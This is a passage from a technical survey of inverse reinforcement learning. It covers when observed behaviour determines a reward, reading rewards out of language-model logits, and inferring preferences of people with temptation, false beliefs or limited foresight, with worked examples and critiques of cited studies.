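| GenPQR | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR, a 2020 predecessor that needs an anchor action | 0.79 | 0.69 |
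| Reward from the adversarial method that estimated the policy | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| log π alone | 3.40 | 0.37 |

All four predicted new actions equally well, because they shared a policy, but one of the rewards had no correlation with the truth. Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well a method recovers the true reward. A better policy estimate, from an ordinary classifier in the first step, did reduce GenPQR's error to 0.37.

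GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR grew with the number of actions. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. DeepPQR learns a key quantity only from the roughly 800 steps in which the agent took the anchor action, whereas GenPQR uses every recorded step.

The normalisation can also come from data. Another experiment used a separate dataset, which recorded rewards but not actions, to estimate the average reward in each state. With 5,000 of these trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. In practice, this requires a measured outcome that is the same as the person's reward. Survival figures could normalise the rewards of a doctor who cares only about survival, but not those of a doctor who also considers her patients' comfort.

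Every simulated agent chose according to the soft Bellman equations, with a known β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* states that if a person doesn't choose this way, the computed reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own. This is because any policy that gives every action some probability has a reward function that explains it. For an office worker who just prefers the nearer machine, the computed reward could still be 1.39 units higher for coffee than for tea. Since the formula can fit anyone perfectly, a perfect fit is no evidence that she is a noisy maximiser.

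### The same person in several environments

Swapping the machine and the kettle would show which column of the corridor table is right, without assuming anything about the reward of walking. In general, the same reward must satisfy the inversion formula in both environments, each with its own policy and V. With 20 states and 5 actions, setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives 100 equations for 40 unknown values of V. Some of the equations may be redundant, and if the two environments have the same transition probabilities, the second adds no information. But Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant.

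The surplus equations can also reveal some failures of the model. A reward that fits the person's behavior in one environment always exists, but a person with strong habits or false beliefs may behave across two environments in ways that no single reward function explains.

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments they come from. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose. In each round, it picks an environment from a fixed list and observes an expert acting there. This suits cases in which the environment is easy to change, such as a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

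The learner first cycles through the list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, which is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, it then works out how much a small change in each combination of weights would change the expert's policy. Some combinations, including those that amount to shaping, have no effect on the policy, so more demonstrations in that environment would not reveal them. The learner picks the environment most informative about what its earlier choices left uncertain.

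Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst regret across the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Regret is the value lost by following the best policy for the inferred reward rather than for the true reward. A new environment adds a further loss, which depends on aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal. Making the list more varied can reduce this further loss, but collecting more demonstrations can't.

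The experiments used small random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner saw 100 demonstrations across ten environments that differed to varying degrees. Its worst regret over 1,000 new environments was 0.14 with the two-phase method and 0.20 when it just cycled through the environments. Skipping the first phase gave the best result, 0.13, although the proofs depend on that phase.

A reward learned in one environment had a regret of 0.24, worse than the 0.20 from copying the expert's policy in one environment. In this test, inferred rewards transferred better than copied policies only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

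In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active selection without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often picked mazes with no solution. When walls blocked every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that the other squares were all worth the same.

The experts in all these tests were simulated noisy maximisers, and the method takes β as known. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold if β is wrong or the expert is otherwise imperfect, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. The guarantees are therefore weaker for a person whose mistakes are large and systematic than for one who makes small slips.

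### Reading a reward out of a language model

A language model is already an estimated policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and developers train it to make human text as probable as possible. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes a reward from this policy. In its MDP, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added.

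The network computes a score for each token, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule. Fitting the soft Bellman model to text means finding Q values that make the text as probable as possible under the same rule. The two problems are identical, so the logits are a valid solution for Q. Without discounting, the inversion formula gives the reward of a token as

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

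where V is the soft maximum of the logits. Li and colleagues call this the "endogenous reward", and reading it out requires no further training.

However, the logits are only one of many solutions. Adding 100 to every logit in some state changes no probability, but it raises V there by 100. Each token that can be chosen in that state then gains 100 units of reward, and the token that led there loses 100. Training for prediction doesn't determine these offsets. *LC-ERD* (2026) restates the proof and concludes that the logits are the soft Q function because both problems have the same set of solutions. That doesn't follow, because the set has more than one member.

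Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the true reward even from perfect knowledge of the policy. They rely instead on the total for a whole response, in which the V terms cancel except for the one at the prompt:

$$R(\text{response}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt})$$

This reward therefore ranks two answers to the same prompt by their probability under the model. They prove that if the writer of the text noisily maximised some true reward, and the model's log-probabilities are close to the writer's, then the inferred preferences between answers are close to the true ones. But the bound on the error grows with the length of the answers. For answers of 1,000 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token and β = 1, the bound on the difference between the inferred and true preference probabilities is 5, which is uninformative because two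 probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

They also prove that when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward, its regret grows at most in proportion to the length of the response, while the bound for the original model grows with the square of the length. This training can't add knowledge of what people want, because the reward is computed only from the model's own probabilities. Maximising it without constraint would mean always writing the most probable response.

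The reward nevertheless performed well in some tests. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, it was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-trained reward models and 64.6% for the best method that prompted the same language model to act as a judge. It did much better than the trained models on chat but worse than the best of them on mathematics and code. On the hardest comparisons it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. In a separate experiment, training a mathematics model on its own endogenous reward raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%.

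These results support the theory less than they seem to, because the experiments gave later tokens less weight and the theorems don't cover a reward weighted this way. In the mathematics training, each token counted 5% less than the one before, so the first 14 tokens carried about half the total weight. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, and the score again depends on the arbitrary offsets in the logits.

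The formula recovers the objective of an imaginary single author who writes like the whole collection of training text. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists among the assumptions that this text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations, but web text has many authors, who want different things and are sometimes mistaken. If 80% of pages answer a question with a popular misconception and 20% answer it correctly, the reward for the misconception is higher by log 4, even if every author wanted to be right. Li and colleagues warn that training on this reward could amplify a model's biases, including factual errors.

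The prompt also changes the objective, so a language model contains many such rewards, and whoever writes the prompt selects one. When Li and colleagues told the model to judge as an academic, its reward picked the preferred answer to academic questions 77% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt was about literature and art.

Interpreting the computed reward as a human objective is more plausible when the demonstrations come from people with a common purpose. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies similar mathematics to fine-tuning on example answers, where the reward could reflect the aims of the people who wrote or selected the examples. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) instead treats the language model as the agent and infers a reward from its outputs. That reward may help explain what the model's training encouraged, but it is evidence about human objectives only to the extent that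 the training captured them.

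## Restaurant choices: people with false beliefs and shifting preferences

An observer using a noisy-maximiser model would conclude that someone who smokes every day values smoking, even if she regrets each cigarette and wishes she could stop. The model might still predict her next cigarette accurately. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue that an observer should model people's systematic mistakes explicitly instead of treating them as noise. They built planners that hold false beliefs and give in to temptation, and used Bayes' rule to jointly infer what a person wants and where her planning goes wrong.

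### A walk past the doughnut store

The examples involve people looking for lunch on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly nearer the starting point. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, which passes D2, and goes in there instead. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the café.

Alice's path is poor whatever she wants, since she should have gone to D1 for a doughnut or kept walking to the café. Beth's path is longer than necessary. Under a noisy-maximiser model, both paths must be due to chance unless Alice or Beth enjoys the extra walking.

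Evans and colleagues explain shifting preferences with hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of temptation and procrastination in psychology and economics. It multiplies a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. If a step is a day and $k = 1$, a person takes \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, because the wait cuts the value of the \$110 to \$55. But she prefers \$110 in 31 days (worth \$3.44 today) to \$100 in 30 days (worth \$3.23). As the dates approach, she becomes indifferent when the \$100 is nine days away, and then prefers it. With the exponential discounting of the earlier sections, each extra day shrinks a reward by the same factor $γ$, so her ranking would never change.

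A person's choices depend on both her discount function and what she expects to do later. A *naive* planner assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now, while a *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts that her preferences will shift. Suppose, for example, that a doughnut is worth 10 units, a meal at the café is worth 18, and k = 1 per step.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the turning beside D2 |
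|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 6 | 1.43 | |
| D2 | 7 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Café, direct route | 9 | 1.80 | 4.5 |
| Café, long route | 11 | 1.50 | |

Alice, who is naive, sees the direct route to the café as the best option and takes it. At the turning, the doughnut is one step away and the café is three steps away, and she now prefers the doughnut. Beth has the same tastes, but she predicts that she would stop at D2 on the direct route, which makes that route worth only 1.25 to her, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to D1.

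In equations, with the report's symbols, the probability of an action again follows the Boltzmann rule, but values now depend on the delay $d$:

$$\pi_d(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q_d(s,a)}$$

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,R(s,a) + E\big[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take there. The naive planner expects to choose $a'$ according to $\pi_{d+1}$, still discounting from today, while the sophisticated planner expects to choose it according to $\pi_0$, discounting from the moment of choice. Both planners actually choose according to $\pi_0$, so only the sophisticated planner predicts her own behaviour correctly.

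### Inferring tastes, beliefs and temptation together

A person may also be wrong about the world. Evans and colleagues represent her beliefs as a probability distribution $p(s)$ over possible states, such as the noodle shop being open or closed. When she observes $o$, she updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, $p(s \mid o) \propto p(s)\,p(o \mid s)$. To evaluate an action, she averages its value over the states she considers possible.

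Five things now describe a person: her beliefs $p(s)$, her reward function $R$, her type $Y$ (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), her impatience $k$ and her rationality coefficient β. Calling the whole set θ, the observer computes

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

where $a_{0:T}$ is the sequence of actions. The prior treats the five as independent and spreads probability evenly over a limited range for each. Evans and colleagues wrote the planners as short programs in WebPPL, a language that carries out the Bayesian inference automatically. An observer who wants to add another bias only has to change the program for the planner. The cost is computation, since the inference tries out every combination of values on a grid, which is practical only for small problems.

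The model infers from Alice's path that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to walk past D2. With the numbers in the table and no noise, the café has to be worth between 14.3 and 20 units. A preference for the café therefore explains her path, even though she ended up in a doughnut store.

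Beth's detour gives a similar range. The café must be worth at least 17.1 units to justify the extra steps, but if it were worth more than 20, she could have taken the direct route without giving in to the doughnut. If she is more impatient, with k = 2, the range is 17.7 to 23.3, because she needs a stronger preference for the café to resist. The posterior shows the same relation, with high probability where the café's value and the strength of discounting are in balance.

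But if the noodle shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew that, her path could also mean that she was heading for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The posterior gives high probability to her having both a strong belief that the shop was open and a strong liking for noodles. If she believed it was closed, her path carries no information about how much she likes noodles.

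In the last example, the same person makes three trips on different maps, ending at a doughnut store twice and at the café once, by Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that she prefers the café, although counting her choices would suggest she prefers doughnuts. The two doughnut trips are only weak evidence against the café, because a person prone to temptation might make them even if she preferred the café. The detour is hard to explain unless she was avoiding something. The probability rises if the prior makes very noisy people less likely. Without time inconsistency, the model infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the detour as noise, which also makes its predictions of her future choices vaguer.

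Still, 0.59 is close to even. If the observer started with even odds, the three trips multiplied those odds by only 1.4, compared with 20 for the three cups of coffee under the simple Boltzmann model. Allowing for more kinds of mistake makes each choice weaker evidence about tastes.

### What human judges concluded

Alice is fictional, so Evans and colleagues could not check the model's conclusions with her. Instead, they ran three experiments comparing its conclusions with those of people who saw the same paths.

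In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The explanations for Alice were that the doughnuts tempted her, she wanted variety, she preferred doughnuts, or the café was too far. Those for Beth were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked the walk, or wanted to try the noodle shop. People rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

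This supports the idea that people find such explanations natural, particularly since the options came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own explanations. It doesn't test whether people can infer the preference, because the earlier trips had already suggested it.

In the second experiment, the judges saw a single path, without the earlier trips or the assurance that the walker knew which places were open, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one judges explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". One judge wrote that Alice "did not know there was a closer location", which the researchers matched to a belief that D1 had less than a 15% chance of being open. A judge could also suppose that the walker liked one doughnut branch more than the other.

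The three highest-scoring categories were the same for people and the model on both paths, but this is mild agreement because the only category left was "other". False beliefs and simple preferences scored above temptation, which is a more informative result. In the model, this happens because a tempted walker takes Alice's or Beth's path only if her tastes and impatience fall within the narrow ranges worked out above. A walker with a false belief would take the same path under a much wider range of tastes.

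In the third experiment, fifty people saw the three trips and said whether the walker preferred the café or the doughnut store. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the café, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, and compare this with the model's 59%. If each person gave one answer, though, 7 points is only one standard error, and the 95% interval is about 14 points either way, from 40% to 68%, which includes an even split.

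The two percentages also measure different things. If every judge had been 59% sure of the café and had given the more likely answer, all 50 would have chosen it. The experiment does show that people don't simply count visits, since about 27 of the 50 judged that the walker preferred the restaurant she had visited less often.

### Do people infer goals by inverting a plan?

Psychologists had already tested whether this kind of calculation describes human judgement. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people understand an action by asking which goal would make it a sensible plan. They cite studies suggesting that this tendency starts early, in which infants of six to twelve months expected even simple moving shapes to take an efficient path to a goal, including when the obstacles changed.

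In their experiments, a dot moved through a maze of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. The cover story described the dots as intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 people watched the dot until the animation paused, then rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had in mind at an earlier point. The model treats the dot as a noisy maximiser that pays a small cost for each move until it reaches its goal, and applies Bayes' rule to the goals. Baker and colleagues tried three versions of this model and a simple rule based on the last move, and calculated how closely each one's answers correlated with people's:

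| How the observer explains the movement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals did best, but the simple rule came close without any planning. The difference was clearest when the maze had a wall with a gap that gave a short cut to goal B. A dot that went round the wall was probably not heading for B. Some steps later, the dot's latest move fitted goals A and B equally well, and the simple rule rated them about equal. People and the planning models both rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The people were reasoning about a path that the dot could have taken and didn't, which is also how an observer learns from Beth's detour.

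These models assumed that the dot's beliefs matched the real maze. They also did not represent temptation, so the changing-goal version would presumably treat Alice's turn into D2 as a change of mind. Evans and colleagues' model can instead explain the turn as giving in to temptation. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because she got what she wanted if she changed her mind, but might be grateful for a route that avoids the doughnuts if she was tempted.

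### Is the judges' answer the right one?

Agreement with human judges shows that a model draws the conclusions people would draw. These experiments couldn't show whether those conclusions are correct, because Alice and Beth are drawings with no preferences of their own. Evans and colleagues rely on the assumption that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations. That assumption is reasonable for choices about where to eat, since most people know from experience what it is like to avoid a street because of the bakery on it.

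However, the judges and the model may make the same mistakes. The researchers put temptation and false belief into the model because people commonly explain behaviour that way, so some agreement was likely even if those explanations are often wrong. A real Beth might have taken the long way round to avoid a noisy road, and 40 strangers looking at a map could not have known that. People are also less familiar with the decisions where help would be most useful, such as choosing a pension. Evans and colleagues name alternatives to human judgement and more realistic settings as their two priorities for further work.

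A better test would use evidence from Alice herself. She could order her lunch at nine in the morning, when the café and the doughnuts are equally far off. If she orders from the café but still stops at D2 whenever she walks, that would support the temptation explanation in a way that a panel of judges could not.

Even this test depends on which of Alice's choices counts as her preference. In the model, "prefers the café" means that the café has the higher reward before discounting. This treats her plan for the walk as reflecting her objective and her choice at the doughnut store as a mistake. Many people would agree, but this is a normative assumption that her movements alone can't establish.

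### Mistaken ideas about how things work

The restaurant model covers false beliefs about facts, such as whether a shop is open. People can also be wrong about what their actions do. Someone may turn a thermostat up to 28 degrees because she thinks this will warm the room faster. An observer who assumes she understands thermostats will infer that she likes a very hot room.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such a person as a noisy maximiser in the world she imagines. They cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. They first infer the person's beliefs from her behaviour in tasks with known rewards, as in the tennis study mentioned earlier, then use these beliefs to infer her reward in a task where it is unknown. An observer could ask her to bring the room to 20 degrees for a guest,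 see her set the thermostat to 28, and later interpret the same setting correctly when she is alone.

For each known task, the method looks for $Q$ values that make her actions probable and satisfy the soft Bellman equation, with her believed transition probabilities $\hat P$ in place of the true ones. The rewards differ from task to task, but $\hat P$ is the same in all of them. With only one task, the observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that she believes every action leads straight to the goal. That explanation fails with nine tasks, because she can't believe that the same action leads straight to nine different goals. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the possible beliefs to outcomes that some available action could really produce, as when a person confuses two buttons. This helped when her beliefs were close to the truth.

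The researchers tested how well different methods recovered the rewards of simulated people in a grid world. Standard maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people's beliefs are correct, learned the wrong rewards. It learned accurate rewards when given the beliefs learned from the known tasks. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together from the same behaviour did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method.

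Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, and most crashed often. Their play was best explained by a belief that the game ran slower than it did. The researchers then added software that calculated where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game and chose the action that came closest to that result in the real one. With this assistance, players landed successfully significantly more often, and their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

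The assistance clearly helped, but this doesn't establish that players believed the game was slower than it was. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly would also play as though the game were slow, and would benefit when the craft moved 30% more slowly, as it did with assistance. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people may know the true rules but plan with simplified ones because the true rules are too hard to plan with. The explanation hardly matters for landing the craft, but it could matter for inferring what someone wants, because a person with slow reactions and a person with false beliefs would behave differently in a task that allows plenty of time.

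Tasks with known rewards are not always available. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate rewards and beliefs together, and use a prior to limit how far the beliefs may stray from reality. They look for the $R$ and $\hat P$ that maximise the average over the recorded steps of

$$\log \pi(a \mid s; R, \hat P) + \lambda \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)$$

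The first term favours explanations that make the person's actions probable. The second favours beliefs that make the observed results of those actions probable, and λ represents how accurate the observer assumes the person's beliefs are. Without the second term, either a high reward or an optimistic belief can explain the same action. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket may place a huge value on the prize or greatly overestimate her chance of winning.

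Wei and colleagues showed the effect on a 25-square grid, where a simulated expert travelled from one corner to the opposite one. They expressed the reward as the probability that each square was the target, so the correct value for the far corner was 1. With λ = 0.001, the estimate for that corner was 0.21, and the inferred beliefs included many impossible diagonal moves towards the goal. With λ = 0.5 the estimate was 0.43, and with λ = 10 it was 0.41, with fewer impossible moves. Fixing the beliefs in advance by fitting them to the recorded transitions gave an estimate of 0.36.

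A large λ worked well here because the expert had no peculiar beliefs to discover. For the woman with the thermostat, a large λ would again lead the observer to conclude that she likes a very hot room. The method also did best in six of nine tests with simulated robots, but those tests measured how well the learned policy performed, and Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work. The data don't determine how much error to allow, so the observer still has to choose.

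### Two reasons to buy a gym membership

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future may be unable to recover her objective. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) begins with a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. If she discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, with k = 1, then buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

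A naive planner therefore joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated planner doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the *resolute* planner, who keeps to the preferences she started with and so joins and exercises. The three differ only because discounting is hyperbolic. They all act the same way under exponential discounting, the only kind under which preferences never reverse.

Now suppose an observer sees the naive planner join and go home, over and over. The original rewards explain this, but so does a quite different set:

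| Action | She wants to get fit | She likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, a naive planner values joining at 1 when she decides whether to join, and exercising at −1 when she decides whether to exercise. Her choice probabilities are therefore identical at every β, and no amount of data from this gym could separate the two explanations. Yet without discounting, the best plan in the first column is to join and exercise, for a total of 13, and in the second it is to join and go home, for a total of 1. A friend who wants to help has to know whether to drag her to the gym. (For a sophisticated planner, changing the 1 in the second column to −1 produces the same kind of ambiguity.)

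Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in general. For naive and sophisticated planners with Boltzmann noise, in tasks that must end after a limited number of steps, behaviour determines the reward only up to a version of potential shaping. For any number Φ(s) subtracted from the values of all the actions in a state s, there is another reward function that gives exactly the same policy. As the previous section explained, shaping is harmless for an exponential planner as long as the discount factor and the environment stay the same. But helping a person resist temptation requires evaluating her rewards with a different discount function from her own, and then shaping can change which plan is best.

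This problem arises in nearly all the environments that the theory covers, whenever the person and the helper discount a one-step delay differently. With k = 1, a reward one step away counts for half, so the result applies to every exponential discount factor except 0.5. In these cases, for any true reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour but has a different best plan.

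Evans and colleagues could still favour the café because they allowed only a few reward functions. In their model, each restaurant provides one reward on arrival and another a step later, with the same values on every map. This excludes a walker who enjoys setting off towards a café she doesn't intend to visit, which would be the equivalent of liking the membership card. Observing a walker on several maps can also help, as data from several environments did in the exponential case. But the researchers assumed that only restaurants matter, and an observer of a real person would need some reason to believe that.

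Skalse and Abate leave open which type of planner fits people best. Their results also cover someone who counts the rewards of the next few steps in full and ignores later rewards, since this is also non-exponential discounting.

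## Road crossing and overtaking: people who plan a few steps ahead

Alice knew where the café was but gave in to temptation on the way, while another walker might miss a better lunch because she didn't plan as far as the next street. The number of possible sequences of moves multiplies with every step, so people often plan part of the way, act, and then plan again. A model with bounded planning depth assumes that the person works out what she can reach within h steps and ignores or roughly estimates anything beyond that.

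Suppose a walker stands at a corner. A kiosk two steps to the left sells a snack worth 2 units to her, and a street market six steps to the right is worth 10. She looks only three steps ahead, so she sees 2 units on the left and nothing on the right. With β = 1, she goes left with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 88%.

Suppose an observer assumes that she considers the whole map, and thinks the market is worth either 10 units to her or nothing. He would expect her to go left 88% of the time if the market were worth nothing, but only about once in 3,000 walks if it were worth 10. Seeing her go to the kiosk once would therefore multiply his odds that she is indifferent to the market by about 2,600, and he would wrongly conclude that she is. An observer who knew that she looks three steps ahead would predict 88% in both cases, so he would learn nothing about the market from this corner and would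 have to watch her start closer to it. If she then went in, the first observer would struggle to explain the two walks together, unless she strongly disliked walking.

Someone who discounts heavily gives distant rewards less weight, but this walker gives the market none. The discounter may have considered the market and decided against it, while this walker might go there if simply told about it.

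### Telling a person from a copy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) looked for limited foresight in people playing two video games. In the first, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads. They earned points for progress and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points when a car hit them, depending on the car's colour. The second used data from an earlier study in which 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. Their score grew with the square of their speed until they crashed, ran out of fuel or passed every car. Most drove boldly, and 72% of episodes ended in a collision.

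A snapshot of the crossing game is a list of 113 numbers, so there are far too many states for a table. The researchers built on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It needs only recordings of the person and a simulator of the game, and it repeats three steps:

1. A policy, in the form of a neural network, plays the game and produces recordings of its own.
2. A second network, the discriminator, looks at single steps from both sets of recordings and estimates the probability that each one came from the person.
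3. The reward function comes out of the discriminator, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more of that reward, which makes its play harder to tell from the person's.

The third step works because the discriminator has a special form. It learns a score $f$ for each step and computes the probability that the step is human as

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

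where π is the current policy. Suppose that, with a car approaching, a participant waits at the kerb 80% of the time and steps out 20% of the time, while the policy does each half the time. If both reach this situation equally often, the best discriminator gives a wait a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 62% chance of being human and a step into the road a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 29% chance. The scores that produce these figures are log 0.8, or −0.22, for waiting and log 0.2, or −1.61, for stepping out. Training on them makes the policy wait more often. Once it waits 80% of the time too, the best discriminator gives 50% to everything, and the scores are still −0.22 and −1.61.

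Once the policy matches the person, $f$ equals log π, which has the same ambiguity as in the corridor example. Standard AIRL therefore splits the score into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The terms in Φ are meant to absorb the shaping, and $r$ is the reward that the researcher reports.

### One reward and four depths

Standard AIRL trains the policy to maximise reward over the whole episode. Kim and colleagues replaced its single policy with four that share one reward function but plan to different depths. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the crossing game, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 for the highway, which is 2.4 to 4.8 seconds of driving. In training, the policy for depth h gets explicit credit for the rewards of the next h steps, and a critic network estimates the value of whatever follows. The researchers also fixed Φ at zero, so that estimates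 of later value would stay in the critics and out of the shared reward.

After this training, a further network called the router looks at each state and divides the weight among the four depths. The predicted behaviour is the weighted mixture

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

The researchers train the router to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible, while the policies and the reward stay fixed. They call the whole method state-conditional AIRL, or SC-AIRL, and trained it separately for each participant. Training took up to 75 hours for the crossing game.

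Each policy is a network that reacts to the present state. Depth affects only how the policy learned, so a model with a depth of 10 doesn't search ten moves ahead when it acts. Kim and colleagues show that with perfect critics, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth. The four policies differ because the critics are imperfect, and a critic's errors depend on its training in simulation as well as on the participant. The researchers therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight.

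### How well the mixture predicted people

The test used crossing maps and traffic scenarios held out from the training data. The table shows how often each model's most probable action was the one the participant took.

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth only (5 steps for crossing, 12 for the highway) | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four depths, with weights fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
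| Four depths, with weights chosen by state (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation learning | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

Two adversarial methods that copy behaviour without learning a reward did worse than standard AIRL in both games. SC-AIRL was the best of the models that learn a reward, but ordinary imitation learning predicted actions better than any of them. On the highway, participants did nothing in 79.4% of the test states, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would also have beaten SC-AIRL.

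SC-AIRL's probabilities are weaker than its accuracy suggests. It gave the participants' actions an average log-probability of −1.58 for crossing and −1.51 for the highway, while guessing evenly among the five actions would score −log 5, or −1.61. Standard AIRL scored −15.7 and −4.4 because it often gave high probability to the wrong action. A mixture of policies is less prone to this, whatever their depths, because when one policy is wrong, another can still give the right action a reasonable probability.

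It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from foresight. In one highway training run, standard AIRL predicted 62.4% of actions correctly, the four policies with equal weights 68.8%, and the router 72.0%. About two thirds of the gain came from having several policies, without choosing among them by state. No baseline combined several full-horizon AIRL policies, a comparison that would have shown whether different depths were needed. Unlike standard AIRL, the router also learns directly from the person's actions, as imitation learning does. The second row of the table is better evidence for limited depth because it involves a single policy. Limiting the explicit credit to five steps accounts for more than half of the gain in the crossing game, but only about a quarter on the highway.

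The models' own play also supports the idea. On the test maps, participants crossed safely 52% of the time. The standard AIRL policies crossed safely 27 percentage points more often than the people they imitated, the SC-AIRL policies 8 points more often, and the imitation learning policies 14 points less often. If people plan less thoroughly than standard AIRL assumes, its full-horizon planner should cross more safely than they do.

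### A different planner, much the same reward

In the example of the kiosk and the market, changing the assumed planning depth reversed the conclusion about what the walker wanted. The effect was smaller in the two games. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards from SC-AIRL and standard AIRL over all five actions in thousands of states for each participant. The average correlation was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway. When they retrained SC-AIRL with a different random seed, the new reward's correlation with the reward from the first run was about 0.80 for crossing and 0.87 for the highway. Changing the planner therefore altered the reward only a little more than repeating the training did.

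This agreement could be reassuring, since an objective that stays the same when the assumed planner changes is less likely to be an artefact of that assumption. But the two methods might have agreed because they used the same recordings and the same small reward network, and added the same bonuses and penalties from the game to the learned reward. In the crossing game, for example, the policies received up to 100 units for finishing and lost up to 100 for being hit, so the researchers partly assumed how much each participant minded a collision.

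The form of the discriminator is another reason to expect agreement. As the kerb example showed, the score $f$ ends up at log π for any policy that matches the person, however far ahead that policy plans. In SC-AIRL, $f$ is the reported reward, and in standard AIRL, the reported reward correlated with $f$ at about 0.8. If both methods succeeded completely, their scores would agree perfectly, even if their accounts of how the person plans contradicted each other.

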